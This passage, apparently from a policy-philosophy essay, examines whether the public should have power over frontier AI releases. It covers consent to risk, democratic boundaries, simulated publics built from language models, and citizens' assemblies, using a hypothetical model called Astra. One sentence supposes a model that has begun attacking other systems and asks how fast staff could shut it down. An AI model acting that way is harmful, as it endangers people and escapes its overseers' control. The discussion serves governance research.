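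Christiano thinks democracy is valuable in itself but only under certain conditions, just as pleasure might be valuable in itself but worthless when a sadist gets it from someone's pain. He would limit democracy by undemocratic means if it would otherwise lead to severe injustice and the alternative would do much better. His disagreement with Arneson therefore matters most when a regulator would do only slightly better than the public, because Arneson would still choose the regulator while Christiano would leave the decision with the public.

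### Users can switch but bystanders cannot

Steingrüber and Baum examine a different intrinsic argument, that experts or companies coerce people when they decide an AI system's values. They imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its developer's rules forbid it. The developer has restricted what the assistant's users can do, even though it has not ordered anyone to become a vegetarian.

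They identify four things that anyone using this argument to defend democratic control must show. Their paper is about an AI's values, so the last column of the table extends these requirements to catastrophic risk.

| What the argument has to show | Difficulty with an AI's values | Difficulty with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can coerce people through AI | Users who can easily switch to another system are not coerced | Bystanders cannot switch, but endangering people may not be coercion |
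| The coercion would be unjustified | Defenders of democracy stress moral uncertainty, yet they have to assume that coercion is wrong | Almost everyone agrees that endangering people needs a justification, but not on what would be enough |
| A democratic process could justify it | The rules of the process need a justification too, and people may agree on very little | People may agree that catastrophes are terrible but not on an acceptable chance of one |
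| Experts could not prevent or justify it | Laws against monopoly could give users a choice of systems | A choice of systems does not protect bystanders |

Steingrüber and Baum compare the meat-free assistant to a supermarket that sells only vegan food. Its customers cannot buy meat there, but nobody is coercing them as long as they can easily shop elsewhere. It would be coercive if everyone had to use the same assistant to buy groceries. Whether an AI's values are coercive therefore depends on what alternatives people have, and a government could prevent the coercion by making sure people can always choose between AIs with different values.

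The dialysis patient has no such choice. If she cancels her ChatGPT account and subscribes to Claude, other people can still use Astra to attack her hospital. More competition frees users from one company's values, but it could also increase the danger to bystanders like her. If ten developers each release a model with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 100.

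However, being unable to opt out of a risk does not make the risk a form of coercion. The meat-free assistant immediately limits what its users can do, whereas the patient can still do everything she could do before Astra's release unless an attack happens. It is more accurate to say that OpenAI has endangered her. That still needs a justification, because people need a good reason to endanger others for much the same reason that they need one to harm them. But the argument then depends on the claim that imposing danger is wrong, so its defenders have to explain why a vote would justify imposing a danger that would otherwise be wrong to impose.

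Steingrüber and Baum's worry about the rules of the process is particularly difficult to resolve here. Counting every vote equally assumes that the programmer and the patient should have equal influence, although the patient has more to lose and might reasonably ask for more weight. Voting on the weights would not help, because someone would have to decide how to weight that vote too.

Experts might also be able to justify a risk without a vote. Steingrüber and Baum mention a decision rule that weighs rival moral views by how likely each is to be correct and selects the option with the highest total score. A regulator could use it to choose between caution and faster medical progress. But the result would depend on the weights, and people with different moral views would want different weights.

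### Control over other people's circumstances

Wielinga and Buijsman base their case for democratic control on how people should relate to one another. They draw on the research on voice and on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation". AI systems often shape those conditions. For example, social media feeds and search engines influence what people know and are hard to avoid, and an algorithm in Austria sorted job seekers into categories. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that developers and officials who control such systems dominate the people affected unless those people have some control in return.

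This argument extends to safety risks more naturally than the argument about coercion does. After Astra's release, a cautious hospital might keep paper records, buy a second phone system and cancel appointments to practice for an attack. OpenAI's decision would then have changed the conditions under which nurses and patients act, even if nobody ever attacked the hospital.

Nearly every successful product changes other people's circumstances to some extent, though. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that Young did not fully specify how severe the influence has to be. A reasonable threshold would cover a danger that could kill people who cannot avoid it, but someone would have to decide exactly where the threshold lies.

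They want affected groups to have representatives whose views receive due weight. A majority vote may not achieve this, since a majority can ignore the same groups that powerful people ignore. Due weight alone might require only that OpenAI listen carefully to a panel. But people who can only advise the company do not control it the way it controls their circumstances. If reciprocity is the aim, people at serious risk seem to need at least a veto or an enforceable right to challenge the decision.

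The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects, among other things, that citizens already have such control through the laws their representatives pass. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a law leaves many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, would not mean that the public had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. Similarly, a law that makes developers publish their safety plans does not show that voters accepted the cyber risk from Astra. If a law specifically allowed a risk, Wielinga and Buijsman think no further vote would be needed in principle, provided that the lawmakers took proper account of the groups affected.

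Participation can also exploit people. A nurse might spend weeks explaining a hospital's weaknesses to OpenAI, only for the company to use her advice to make its model easier to sell. To reduce this risk, Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and letting them focus on the issues that matter to them. They also recommend involving people mainly in governing AI and less in designing it, because governance gives them more control and requires less unpaid expertise.

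### Consent to risk

Some demands for public power are about consent. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement.

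The statement would put the burden of proof on developers, since the ban would remain in place if the public expressed no view. But it does not specify whose support is necessary, how to measure it or how strong it has to be. If a favorable poll were enough, a company could advertise until it got one. A binding referendum would give the public decision power, but not everyone at risk would have consented, since some people would vote against a release and lose. Estlund points out that citizens of a democracy are still under other people's power, because they are subject to what their fellow citizens decide together.

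Others might say that people have already consented by using AI products. Market choices have some advantages over polls and votes. Customers choose for themselves, often with their own money, and can change their minds at any time. A programmer who knows that ChatGPT sometimes writes faulty code and uses it anyway has accepted that risk.

He has not accepted the risk of a cyberattack on the patient's behalf, and he has no right to. Her own ChatGPT account doesn't show that she accepts it either, because deleting the account would leave her in the same danger. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

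In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) put consumer choice on the lowest of four levels of public involvement in AI, because consumers have little influence over how a system works. They argue for a collective right to shape AI, including a say in which risks are acceptable.

Any plausible view has to allow some risks without the consent of everyone exposed to them. If releasing an AI model required every American adult's agreement and only one in a million refused, some 270 people could each block the release, and a worldwide rule would create thousands more vetoes. Requiring everyone's consent would also rule out driving, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and flying, since a crash can kill people on the ground.

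That does not mean developers may impose whatever risks they consider worthwhile. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that it matters whether people expose each other to similar risks. Motorists mostly do, whereas a pilot endangers people on the ground who pose no comparable danger to him. Fletcher used this difference to explain why a plane's owner may owe people on the ground compensation even if nobody was careless. OpenAI is more like the pilot, since nothing the dialysis patient does exposes the company to a similar risk.

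The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that people have a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of those exposed. This standard doesn't permit every risk, but it can permit driving, since a pedestrian might benefit enough from ambulances, buses and deliveries.

The earlier hypothetical release shows how Hansson's standard differs from adding up everyone's gains and losses. At a risk of 1 in 4,000, people outside the company gain $10 billion and face an expected loss of $5 billion. Suppose that patients who rely on vulnerable hospitals receive 1 percent of the benefits, or $100 million, but bear a tenth of the expected loss, or $500 million. They end up $400 million worse off on average, while the rest of the public gains $5.4 billion. A majority might approve the release, but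 Hansson's standard would require something more for the patients, such as better protection for their hospitals.

The comparison with driving is also of limited help to AI companies, because carmakers do not decide on their own how dangerous roads may be. Legislatures set speed limits, require licenses and make drivers buy insurance, and most adults at risk can vote for the legislators. Driving shows that a society can impose risks without unanimous consent, but the people at risk have some power to change the rules.

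### Who belongs to the public

Democratic theorists disagree about who should have a say in a decision. One common answer is everyone the decision affects, and Mushkani and colleagues rely on a version of it. But who is affected often depends on what the voters decide. If they approve Astra, they expose Australians, who had no vote, to the risk that it attacks one of their hospitals. If they block it, Australians might seem to have had no stake in the decision. To avoid this circularity, the political philosopher Robert Goodin proposed in a 2007 article including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a say on nearly everything.

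Being affected by a decision does not always seem to give someone a right to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband greatly affects all of them, but none has a right to vote on it. An AI company could likewise argue that releasing a product is its own business, even if rivals and translators would lose income. This argument works better for lost income than for physical danger, because people have a right not to be harmed, whereas the suitors had no right to the marriage.

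Critics of Goodin such as Ludvig Beckman would instead give a say to everyone who is subject to a decision, meaning everyone it legally binds. On this view, Americans should vote on American laws because they have to obey them. But OpenAI gives the patient no orders, so she is affected by the release without being subject to it. She could demand a say over the law that lets the company release the model, but not over the release itself. A patient in Australia could not demand a say over either, although Astra might endanger her just as much.

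The principle of subjection therefore works well for legislation but leaves out many people whom AI could harm. The principle of affected interests includes them, but it also includes people with only a trivial stake in a model's release. A compromise would give a say to everyone a release might seriously harm. That could mean people in many countries if the model had a small chance of enabling local cyberattacks, and it would mean everyone alive if the model might cause human extinction.

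Those affected by frontier AI arguably include future people, who cannot vote or consent. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016 to speak for them. Public bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, which makes the power closer to advice with a duty to reply than to a veto. A similar official could take part in decisions about AI, but nobody could ask future people whether they approved of what the official said.

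Future people have a stake in avoiding irreversible catastrophes, but they would also benefit if AI led to better medicines or cleaner energy. Delaying AI can be worse for people who are ill now and might die before a treatment arrives than for people born later, who would get it anyway. A vote limited to people alive today could therefore give too little weight to permanent dangers and too much to speed.

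Derek Parfit pointed out that major policies change when people meet and have children, and so change who is born. Someone born a century after Astra's release might never have existed if OpenAI had waited, so it is hard to argue that the release made her life worse. Most philosophers still think it would be wrong to leave future people a ruined world, but it is hard to explain that wrong as a failure to get their consent.

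### What one nation's vote would legitimize

Americans could legitimately vote to restrict OpenAI's releases, since the company operates under American law. They could also vote to accept a risk to themselves, as long as they protected the basic rights of the people they outvoted. Such a vote would be a much better justification for endangering Americans who opposed a release than the current practice of letting OpenAI's leaders decide.

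A vote by Americans to release a frontier AI model would not give them the right to endanger Australians. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, and a release that Americans approved could put the other 96 percent at risk. Australians might see little difference between a decision by OpenAI and one by American voters, because they would have no say in either.

A national vote to block a release is easier to defend than a vote to allow one. Blocking it may deprive a patient in Australia of a useful medicine, but failing to benefit someone is usually easier to justify than endangering her. A nation therefore has a better claim to stop its own companies from creating global risks than to authorize those risks on behalf of everyone else.

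Giving every nation a veto would bring back the problem with unanimous consent, because nearly 200 governments could each block a release. Christiano thinks that for now outsiders should have a say mainly through negotiations between states. Canadians, for example, can influence what happens in the United States through their own government. He adds that governments must represent their citizens and that the stronger side must not take unfair advantage of the weaker. He hopes for more democratic regional and global institutions in the long run, but thinks it would be unwise to weaken existing democracies for their sake.

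Austria's experience with nuclear power shows how little such negotiations may achieve. Austrian voters stopped their own country's plant at Zwentendorf, but in 2000 a Czech plant started up at Temelín, roughly 50 kilometers from the border. Protesters blocked border crossings. That December, the European Commission helped the two governments reach an agreement under which the Czech side would share safety information and assess the plant's environmental impact. Temelín still went into full operation, and the Austrian government could obtain only information and some influence over safety.

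## Hypothetical consent and simulated publics

No one can get consent from everyone a frontier model might endanger, but a developer could try to work out what those people would agree to. Philosophers have long judged laws by imagining such agreement, and language models can now forecast it as a percentage. Both methods cost far less than a vote, but they leave the decision with whoever does the imagining or runs the model.

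### Choosing without knowing who you are

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". These people would know general facts about how societies work, but not whether they were rich or poor, healthy or ill, or what they believed about religion and morality. Nobody could favor their own group, so Rawls thought whatever they chose would be fair. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, and then allow inequalities of wealth only if these helped the worst off.

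Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied the veil of ignorance to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He suggests that people behind the veil would want developers to reduce the risk of accidents and misuse, and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between AI's winners and losers. These principles would count against a developer that ignored safety altogether, but they don't determine how much risk is acceptable, so OpenAI could decide to release GPT-6 Astra and someone else could decide to block it even if both accepted all of them.

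The answer depends on how we assume the person behind the veil deals with risk. The economist John Harsanyi, who published a similar idea before Rawls did, imagined a chooser who had an equal chance of being anybody and would therefore pick whatever was best on average. She would approve the hypothetical release with an accident risk of 1 in 4,000, because people outside the company gain $5 billion on average.

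Rawls's chooser has no idea how likely she is to be any particular person, so she protects whoever ends up worst off. Rawls meant this reasoning for a society's basic institutions, not for individual decisions. But a chooser who applied it here would refuse unless somebody protected the patients at vulnerable hospitals, who lose $400 million on average. Harsanyi thought such caution was absurd as a general rule, because a person who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a much better job in another city in case the plane crashed on the way.

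### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a different test, with a future superintelligence in mind rather than a company. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

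Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligent AI to estimate what all of humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would start from a detailed model of people's minds and act on the wishes that agreed. Unlike in a majority vote, a clear, strong preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent.

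The test is attractive when people are wrong about a fact. A public that overestimates a risk tenfold, and so blocks a release it would benefit from, is like Fred asking for the wrong box. But the programmer and the dialysis patient could both know everything about Astra and still want different things. Yudkowsky's AI was supposed to wait or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, but a developer with a launch date would be tempted to guess what people want instead.

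Yudkowsky also warned against humans using this method on each other. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. OpenAI's leaders are in the politician's position. If they claimed that an informed public would welcome Astra, but a panel that had studied the evidence rejected it, they could not use Yudkowsky's essay to justify going ahead. He was not sure that the method was right for a superintelligence either, and wrote that he might scrap it the following year.

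### Predicting the public's answers

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023) suggested a way to build toward Yudkowsky's idea with language models. Groups of people from different backgrounds would discuss questions about values with the help of an AI system. Developers would train a language model on records of these discussions and then use it to simulate how such groups would discuss new questions.

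Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI at the time but was writing in a personal capacity, gave as one example whether ChatGPT should refuse to tell a racist joke. He expected AI systems to face much weightier questions later, such as which drugs are safe enough to approve. Approving a drug involves the same kind of safety trade-off as releasing a model. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates public opinion on AI policy itself, using language models to predict how adults with different skills would evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

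The accuracy of such predictions depends on what the model knows about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. In the current version, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 some or all of this background and had it predict each person's answers to other survey questions.

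| Method of prediction | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts were barely more useful than assuming that everyone holds the most common opinion. A simulated dialysis patient built from such facts might sound convincing, yet OpenAI might learn very little from it about the real patient. The interviews helped a great deal, and 72.8 percent accuracy is better than it looks, because people themselves changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks.

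The simulations did worse at predicting choices with real consequences. In the games, even the simulations with the most background information were no more accurate than guessing that everyone made the average choice. A binding verdict on Astra may be more like these choices than like a survey answer, though five small games are not much evidence.

A simulation can also be fairly accurate about individuals and still misrepresent the population. The simulated people in the study were too similar to each other. Their answers varied 70 percent as much as real people's when the simulation had only demographic facts, and 87 percent as much when it had the interviews and surveys. Suppose that 16 percent of the public strongly oppose a release and that opinions follow a bell curve. A simulation that got the average opinion right but had only 70 percent of the real variation would show about 8 percent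 strongly opposed.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites an earlier test by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated averages matched real ones, but nearly half of the statistical relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions differed significantly from those in the real survey. Some pointed in the opposite direction. A developer that checked only the averages would miss these errors.

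*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) measured how well models predict the answers of groups such as young women or people with degrees. On new questions, the average error was 3.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4.7 points for a smaller model that Imam trained. On a sample from recent opinion surveys, both were off by about 6 points. Imam's company sells a service that uses the smaller model.

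Every model in this test was given the real national result for each question and had to predict only how a group would differ from it. A developer that had not polled anyone would not have that result, and the test doesn't show that a model could predict it with errors this small.

### A verdict and an estimate of it

When a panel holds decision power, OpenAI's choice depends on what the panel decides, whereas under a hypothetical test it depends on somebody's estimate of what the panel would decide. The estimate and the panel's actual decisions may agree for years, so the difference is easiest to see when people change their minds.

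Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of the public would approve the release of Astra. A week before the launch, criminals use an older AI model to shut down a hospital, and actual support falls to 40 percent. A representative panel with a veto would probably stop the release. The estimate stays at 60 percent until somebody decides to update it, and the people who changed their minds cannot force an update.

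A law could require the company to update the simulation with new polls every week and to obey the result. People's answers would then affect the decision, so they would have some power. But this would amount to a vote by a random sample with prediction error added, and counting the sample's answers directly would be simpler.

The actual verdict deserves deference even though it is unstable too. People in the study by Park and colleagues often contradicted themselves after two weeks, and a close referendum might go the other way a month later. A good model could even be a steadier guide to what people think. But a voter who changes her mind is exercising her power over the decision. If the model is wrong about her, somebody else has made the mistake, and she cannot correct it by voting differently.

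### Close verdicts and convenient conditions

In the Austrian referendum of 1978, 49.5 percent of voters supported starting the nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. A forecast that overstated support by five points would have put it at 54.5 percent, and a government that relied on the forecast would have started the reactor.

Such errors matter more when the vote is closer. The table assumes that forecasts miss by five points on average and that their errors follow a bell curve centered on zero.

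| Vote | Result | Chance that the forecast picks the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Austria 1978, starting the Zwentendorf plant | 50.5% against | 47% |
| Switzerland 2005, moratorium on modified crops | 55.7% in favor | 18% |
| Switzerland 1998, broad limits on gene technology | About 67% against | Less than 1% |

A forecast of this quality would be good enough for a lopsided question but little better than chance for a close one. Real surveys usually become more precise as more people answer, but simulating more people would not help much, because a biased model would repeat its bias however many answers it generated.

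There is some reason to expect a shared bias. Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* quotes Hélène Landemore, who points to an Economist investigation that compared the apparent values of 25 frontier models with surveys from 88 countries. Some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. The investigation examined the models' own answers, and a model could still predict other people's answers well. But a developer would need to test this, especially for countries with little text in the training data.

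Whoever sets up a hypothetical test can influence its result. Suppose a chooser who wants the best average result is considering the hypothetical release at a risk of 1 in 1,800. If she might turn out to be anyone outside the company, she faces an expected loss of $1.1 billion and blocks the release. If she might also turn out to be one of the company's owners, their expected gain of $3.4 billion counts too, and she approves it. Both versions of the veil are defensible, and a developer can choose the one that approves the release.

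The same is true of the informed public. OpenAI could imagine either a public that had read its safety report or one that had also heard from its critics, and the two might disagree.

The accuracy of a simulation depends even on the format of the question. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested an older model, GPT-4o-mini, on 84 policy questions from a large American survey. In one version, they told the model to answer as a member of a particular group and repeated each question 20 times. In the other, they asked it how the group's answers would be distributed. The average answer was closer to the real one in the second version, by about 10 percent of the length of the answer scale. On a yes-or-no question, that would be 10 percentage points, and a smaller error would have reversed the Zwentendorf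 vote.

A developer could get the answer it wanted without falsifying anything, by trying ten reasonable versions of the test and publishing one that came out in favor of the release. Fixing the method in advance is one safeguard. Imam did something similar with a prediction about a planned metro closure, recording a digital fingerprint of the prediction and the scoring rule before seeing any data on passengers' behavior. But a developer could still run the test privately before registering it, so an independent body would have to choose the model and the question, preferably after the developer had submitted its release plan.

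### Dworkin's objection

In a 1973 essay on Rawls, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", not even a weak one. Suppose that on Monday you would have sold a painting for $100 because you did not know its value, but nobody made an offer. On Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. A buyer can't take it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that you would have agreed on Monday.

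Similarly, the patient might have accepted the risk from Astra if OpenAI had asked her at the right moment. Her hypothetical consent would not obligate her now or give OpenAI the permission that a real agreement might have.

Defenders of hypothetical consent can accept all of this and reply that the imagined agreement was meant to test whether a decision is justifiable to the people who have to live with it, not to bind them. Immanuel Kant used the idea of a social contract this way in 1793. He held that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it, and gave the example of a law that reserves the privileges of a ruling class for certain families. Rawls likewise believed that his thought experiment was persuasive because it combined conditions that people already accept as fair.

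When hypothetical consent is used to test whether a decision is justified, it can restrain the public as well as a company. Like Hansson's standard, it could require a majority to protect hospital patients better before approving a release that would leave those patients worse off.

But a decision can be justifiable and still be someone else's to make. If your neighbor is away and you see a bargain she would love, you still may not buy it with her money. In Kant's version of the test, people should regard a law as just if they could possibly agree to it, even if they would probably refuse when asked. A decision could pass this test even though most people reject it, so the test is a poor substitute for asking them.

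Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient. They may assume she would want them to save her life, because they cannot ask her and waiting could kill her. If she is awake and refuses, they may not rely on that assumption. OpenAI's case is closer to the awake patient's, since most of the people Astra might endanger could answer a question about it.

Under this test, people might even choose a real vote. Rawls counted the right to vote among the basic liberties that people would insist on behind the veil, and Gabriel thinks they might want human control partly because they value their freedom. People who did not know whether they would be OpenAI executives or dialysis patients might well refuse to let the executives decide by imagining what the patients would say.

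### What survives when nobody takes part

If a simulation always gave the same verdict as a real panel, it would still provide some of the benefits of public power.

A simulated public could give a developer the same incentive to buy safeguards as a real one. The developer in the worked example would buy its $2 billion safeguard just as readily if the law required it to obey an independent simulation that refused risky releases as reliably as a public body would. It would have no such incentive if it ran the simulation itself and could ignore the result.

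Real simulations are also much easier to game than people. A developer could secretly test thousands of versions of its release plan on a similar model until one was approved. In the five experiments Park and colleagues used, the simulations with the most background information exaggerated the effects by a median factor of about five. A reassuring sentence in the release plan might therefore win over the simulated public while hardly affecting real people. If an accident happened anyway, real people could vote out the government that had allowed it.

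Simulations are less useful as a source of new information. Models can infer a lot from what people have already said. Of the survey questions that Park and colleagues scored, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten but gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. A model might also usefully suggest that hospital phone systems can fail during a cyberattack. But a nurse who works at a particular hospital can tell the panel that its backup plan depends on such a phone system, and a model has no access to that fact unless someone has recorded it.

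If people are more willing to follow a rule because they helped choose it, that effect would probably disappear when the verdict comes from a simulation. They would be in much the same position as the Brown University students who had voted for the fine but had it imposed by a computer.

Equal standing is the hardest benefit for a simulation to reproduce. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss Rahwan's proposal that algorithms could combine people's preferences or make decisions as though behind a veil of ignorance. They object that this leaves out the value of taking part. They also cite Holm, who argues that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of algorithms that make referral decisions. If Holm's view also applied to AI releases, a perfect simulation of the public would lose nothing important. Pettit's view of domination implies that it would still lose a great deal, because OpenAI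 would resemble the kind master however accurate its predictions were.

Differences in accuracy between groups should worry even someone who cares only about accuracy. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes research in Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports that the accuracy of vote predictions for the 2024 European Parliament elections also varied substantially between countries and languages. If a simulated public decides, people in a poorly predicted group have less influence than others because the model gets their views wrong more often.

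Better data can narrow such gaps. In the study by Park and colleagues, the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points when the model had both interviews and surveys. The participants' own consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points between groups. Survey answers alone reduced the gap to 4.5 points, while interviews alone made no clear difference. This is good evidence that developers can partly correct unequal accuracy, but doing so required detailed survey answers from the people being simulated. A developer that can collect those answers could also ask the same people about the release.

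### Keeping language models out of the decision

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue in *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024) that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They consider proposals to have models summarize what citizens say, combine their opinions, and predict how they would vote on new questions.

One of their reasons is that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, and automating them can destroy that value. For example, when the programmer listens to the patient and answers her, he treats her view as one he has to take seriously. If a model instead predicts what each would say and calculates a compromise, they may end up with the same rule for Astra without having listened to each other.

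Their other main reason is that people with unequal power need a fair and transparent way to settle disagreements. Anyone can understand how votes are counted, and observers from both sides can watch the count. The patient would find it much harder to check why a model predicted that people like her would accept the risk, especially if the model belongs to a company that profits from the release.

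A defender of simulations could reply that elected representatives already guess what voters want and often guess badly. The state legislators who wrongly thought their constituents preferred disaster relief to prevention might have benefited from a good forecast. Lazar and Manuali leave room for such uses, because they think language models could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people find information, organize and hold leaders to account. A legislator who consults a forecast remains responsible for her vote and can lose her seat over it. Lazar and Manuali's objection applies much more strongly when the forecast replaces the vote.

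### When nobody can ask the public

Future people cannot vote, so a hypothetical test may be the best way to represent them. Someone choosing a rule for AI releases without knowing whether they are alive today or will be born in 200 years would probably worry less about delay, and more about permanent catastrophe, than today's voters do. Gabriel points out that principles can consider the claims of people not yet born, which an AI that only follows its users' wishes might overlook.

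A language model adds little here because it has no answers from future people to learn from, and nobody alive now can check the estimate against their real verdict. A hypothetical test is therefore better used as an argument that an official for future generations might put to voters than as a calculation that overrides them.

Secret information is a less convincing reason not to ask people. A panel could not publicly discuss how Astra breaks into a particular kind of computer system, because that would help attackers. But a small panel could hear the evidence in private, as grand juries do in the United States. Alternatively, the public could openly set a risk limit and let independent testers apply it to the secret findings. If neither is possible, officials can at least ask themselves whether people who knew the facts would accept the decision. Once the company has fixed the security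 flaw, a real panel could read the file and say whether the officials guessed correctly.

Simulated publics seem most useful for decisions that are too small to put to a real panel. An AI company may have to decide thousands of times a day whether a request for help with computer security is acceptable. No panel could review them all, so the realistic alternative to simulation is a rule written by the company's staff. A panel could set the general standard, a model could predict how the panel would apply it to each request, and the panel could check a random sample of those predictions. If it reviewed 400 decisions and disagreed with 20, the error rate would be about 5 percent, give or take 2 points. The panel would keep its decision power as long as the company had to follow its corrections.

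Some decisions are also too fast for a vote, such as whether to disconnect a model that has begun attacking other systems. Staff would have minutes to act, so a forecast of public opinion would be useful only if somebody had prepared it beforehand. But anyone with time to prepare a forecast would also have time to ask real people which emergencies justify a shutdown.

Developers usually plan the release of a flagship model long in advance, so they can rarely say they had no time to ask the public. They can also reach people more easily than almost any government can. Landemore notes that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and that AI companies could put the same question to hundreds of millions of people within a week. Some dialysis patients whom a cyberattack might endanger would not be among those users, and a developer would have to look for them separately, but it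 would still be asking people instead of predicting their answers.

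## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

If a developer asked hundreds of millions of users about GPT-6 Astra, few would study the model's risks before answering. A citizens' assembly asks far fewer people but gives them time to learn about the question and debate it. However, it is unclear whether an assembly gives any power to people outside it.

### From the invitation to the report

Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 and followed a typical procedure. The organizers sent invitations to 30,000 randomly chosen addresses, and someone volunteered at about 6 percent of them. A computer then drew 110 people from the volunteers so that the group matched the population in age, gender, education, ethnicity and place of residence. The group also matched the population in its level of concern about climate change, because people who care about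 a subject are more likely to volunteer to discuss it.

Members of an assembly usually meet over several weekends and receive a modest payment. They question witnesses, then discuss the evidence in small groups with a moderator who keeps anyone from dominating. They draft recommendations, vote on them (often by secret ballot) and publish a report. Depending on what they promised, the authorities may then have to do nothing, reply in writing, hold a debate in parliament or call a referendum. Occasionally they agree in advance to do what the assembly decides.

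Whoever writes the question has a lot of influence over the answer. If OpenAI asked an assembly which safeguards Astra should have, the company would be assuming that Astra would be released. An assembly that could choose between a full release, a restricted release and no release might reach a different verdict on the same evidence.

One solution is to let citizens choose the question. The parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, set up a permanent citizens' council in 2019 (Internazionale, *Prove pratiche di democrazia*, 2026). The council's 24 members, most of whom have served on earlier assemblies, pick the topic of each new assembly and later check what the parliament has done with the assembly's recommendations.

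Organizers often ask a board with members from opposing camps to choose the witnesses. Choosing balanced witnesses would be difficult if the assembly were about a frontier model, because most of the people who know the model well work for its developer. The assembly would need to hear from outside testers who had their own access to the model.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* supports the division of labor described earlier, in which assemblies set acceptable levels of risk and specialists diagnose technical incidents. It adds that assemblies could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. For example, one panel could set a standard for releases, and another could meet a year later to decide whether OpenAI had followed it.

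### How well 100 people represent the public

Even a perfectly random group differs from the population by chance. If half of the public would approve Astra's release after hearing the evidence, about 19 in 20 random groups of 100 people would contain between 40 and 60 who approved, a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. For groups of 1,000, the margin is about 3 points.

The table shows how much this matters when a panel votes 55 percent to 45, and how likely a panel is to include a dialysis patient, given that about 1 in 500 American adults is on dialysis.

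| Members | Sampling error | Chance that the whole public, after hearing the same evidence, would side with the panel's minority | Chance that the panel includes a dialysis patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 16% | 18% |
| 500 | 4 points | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | Less than 0.1% | 86% |

A panel of 100 could guard against an unrepresentative draw by requiring 60 votes for a release. If exactly 60 members approved, the chance that the public as a whole would reject it would be only about 2 percent. The rule would also make the panel more cautious, because a release with 59 votes would not go ahead.

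Refusals are a bigger problem than chance. Suppose the public is evenly split on releasing Astra, and the organizers invite 30,000 people. If 6 percent of the release's supporters accept and 4 percent of its opponents do, the volunteers will be 900 supporters and 600 opponents. A panel drawn at random from them will be about 60 percent in favor before deliberation begins. Drawing 1,000 people instead of 100 would reduce random variation but leave this bias in place.

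Balancing the panel by age and education corrects for self-selection only if those characteristics explain who accepts the invitation. Asking volunteers about their attitude to AI, as Climate Assembly UK did with climate change, would help more, but organizers can only correct for differences they ask about. People who work night shifts or spend three days a week on dialysis may also have to refuse, however interested they are. Paying for childcare and travel, or holding sessions at a clinic, might let some of them take part.

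### How discussion changes people's minds

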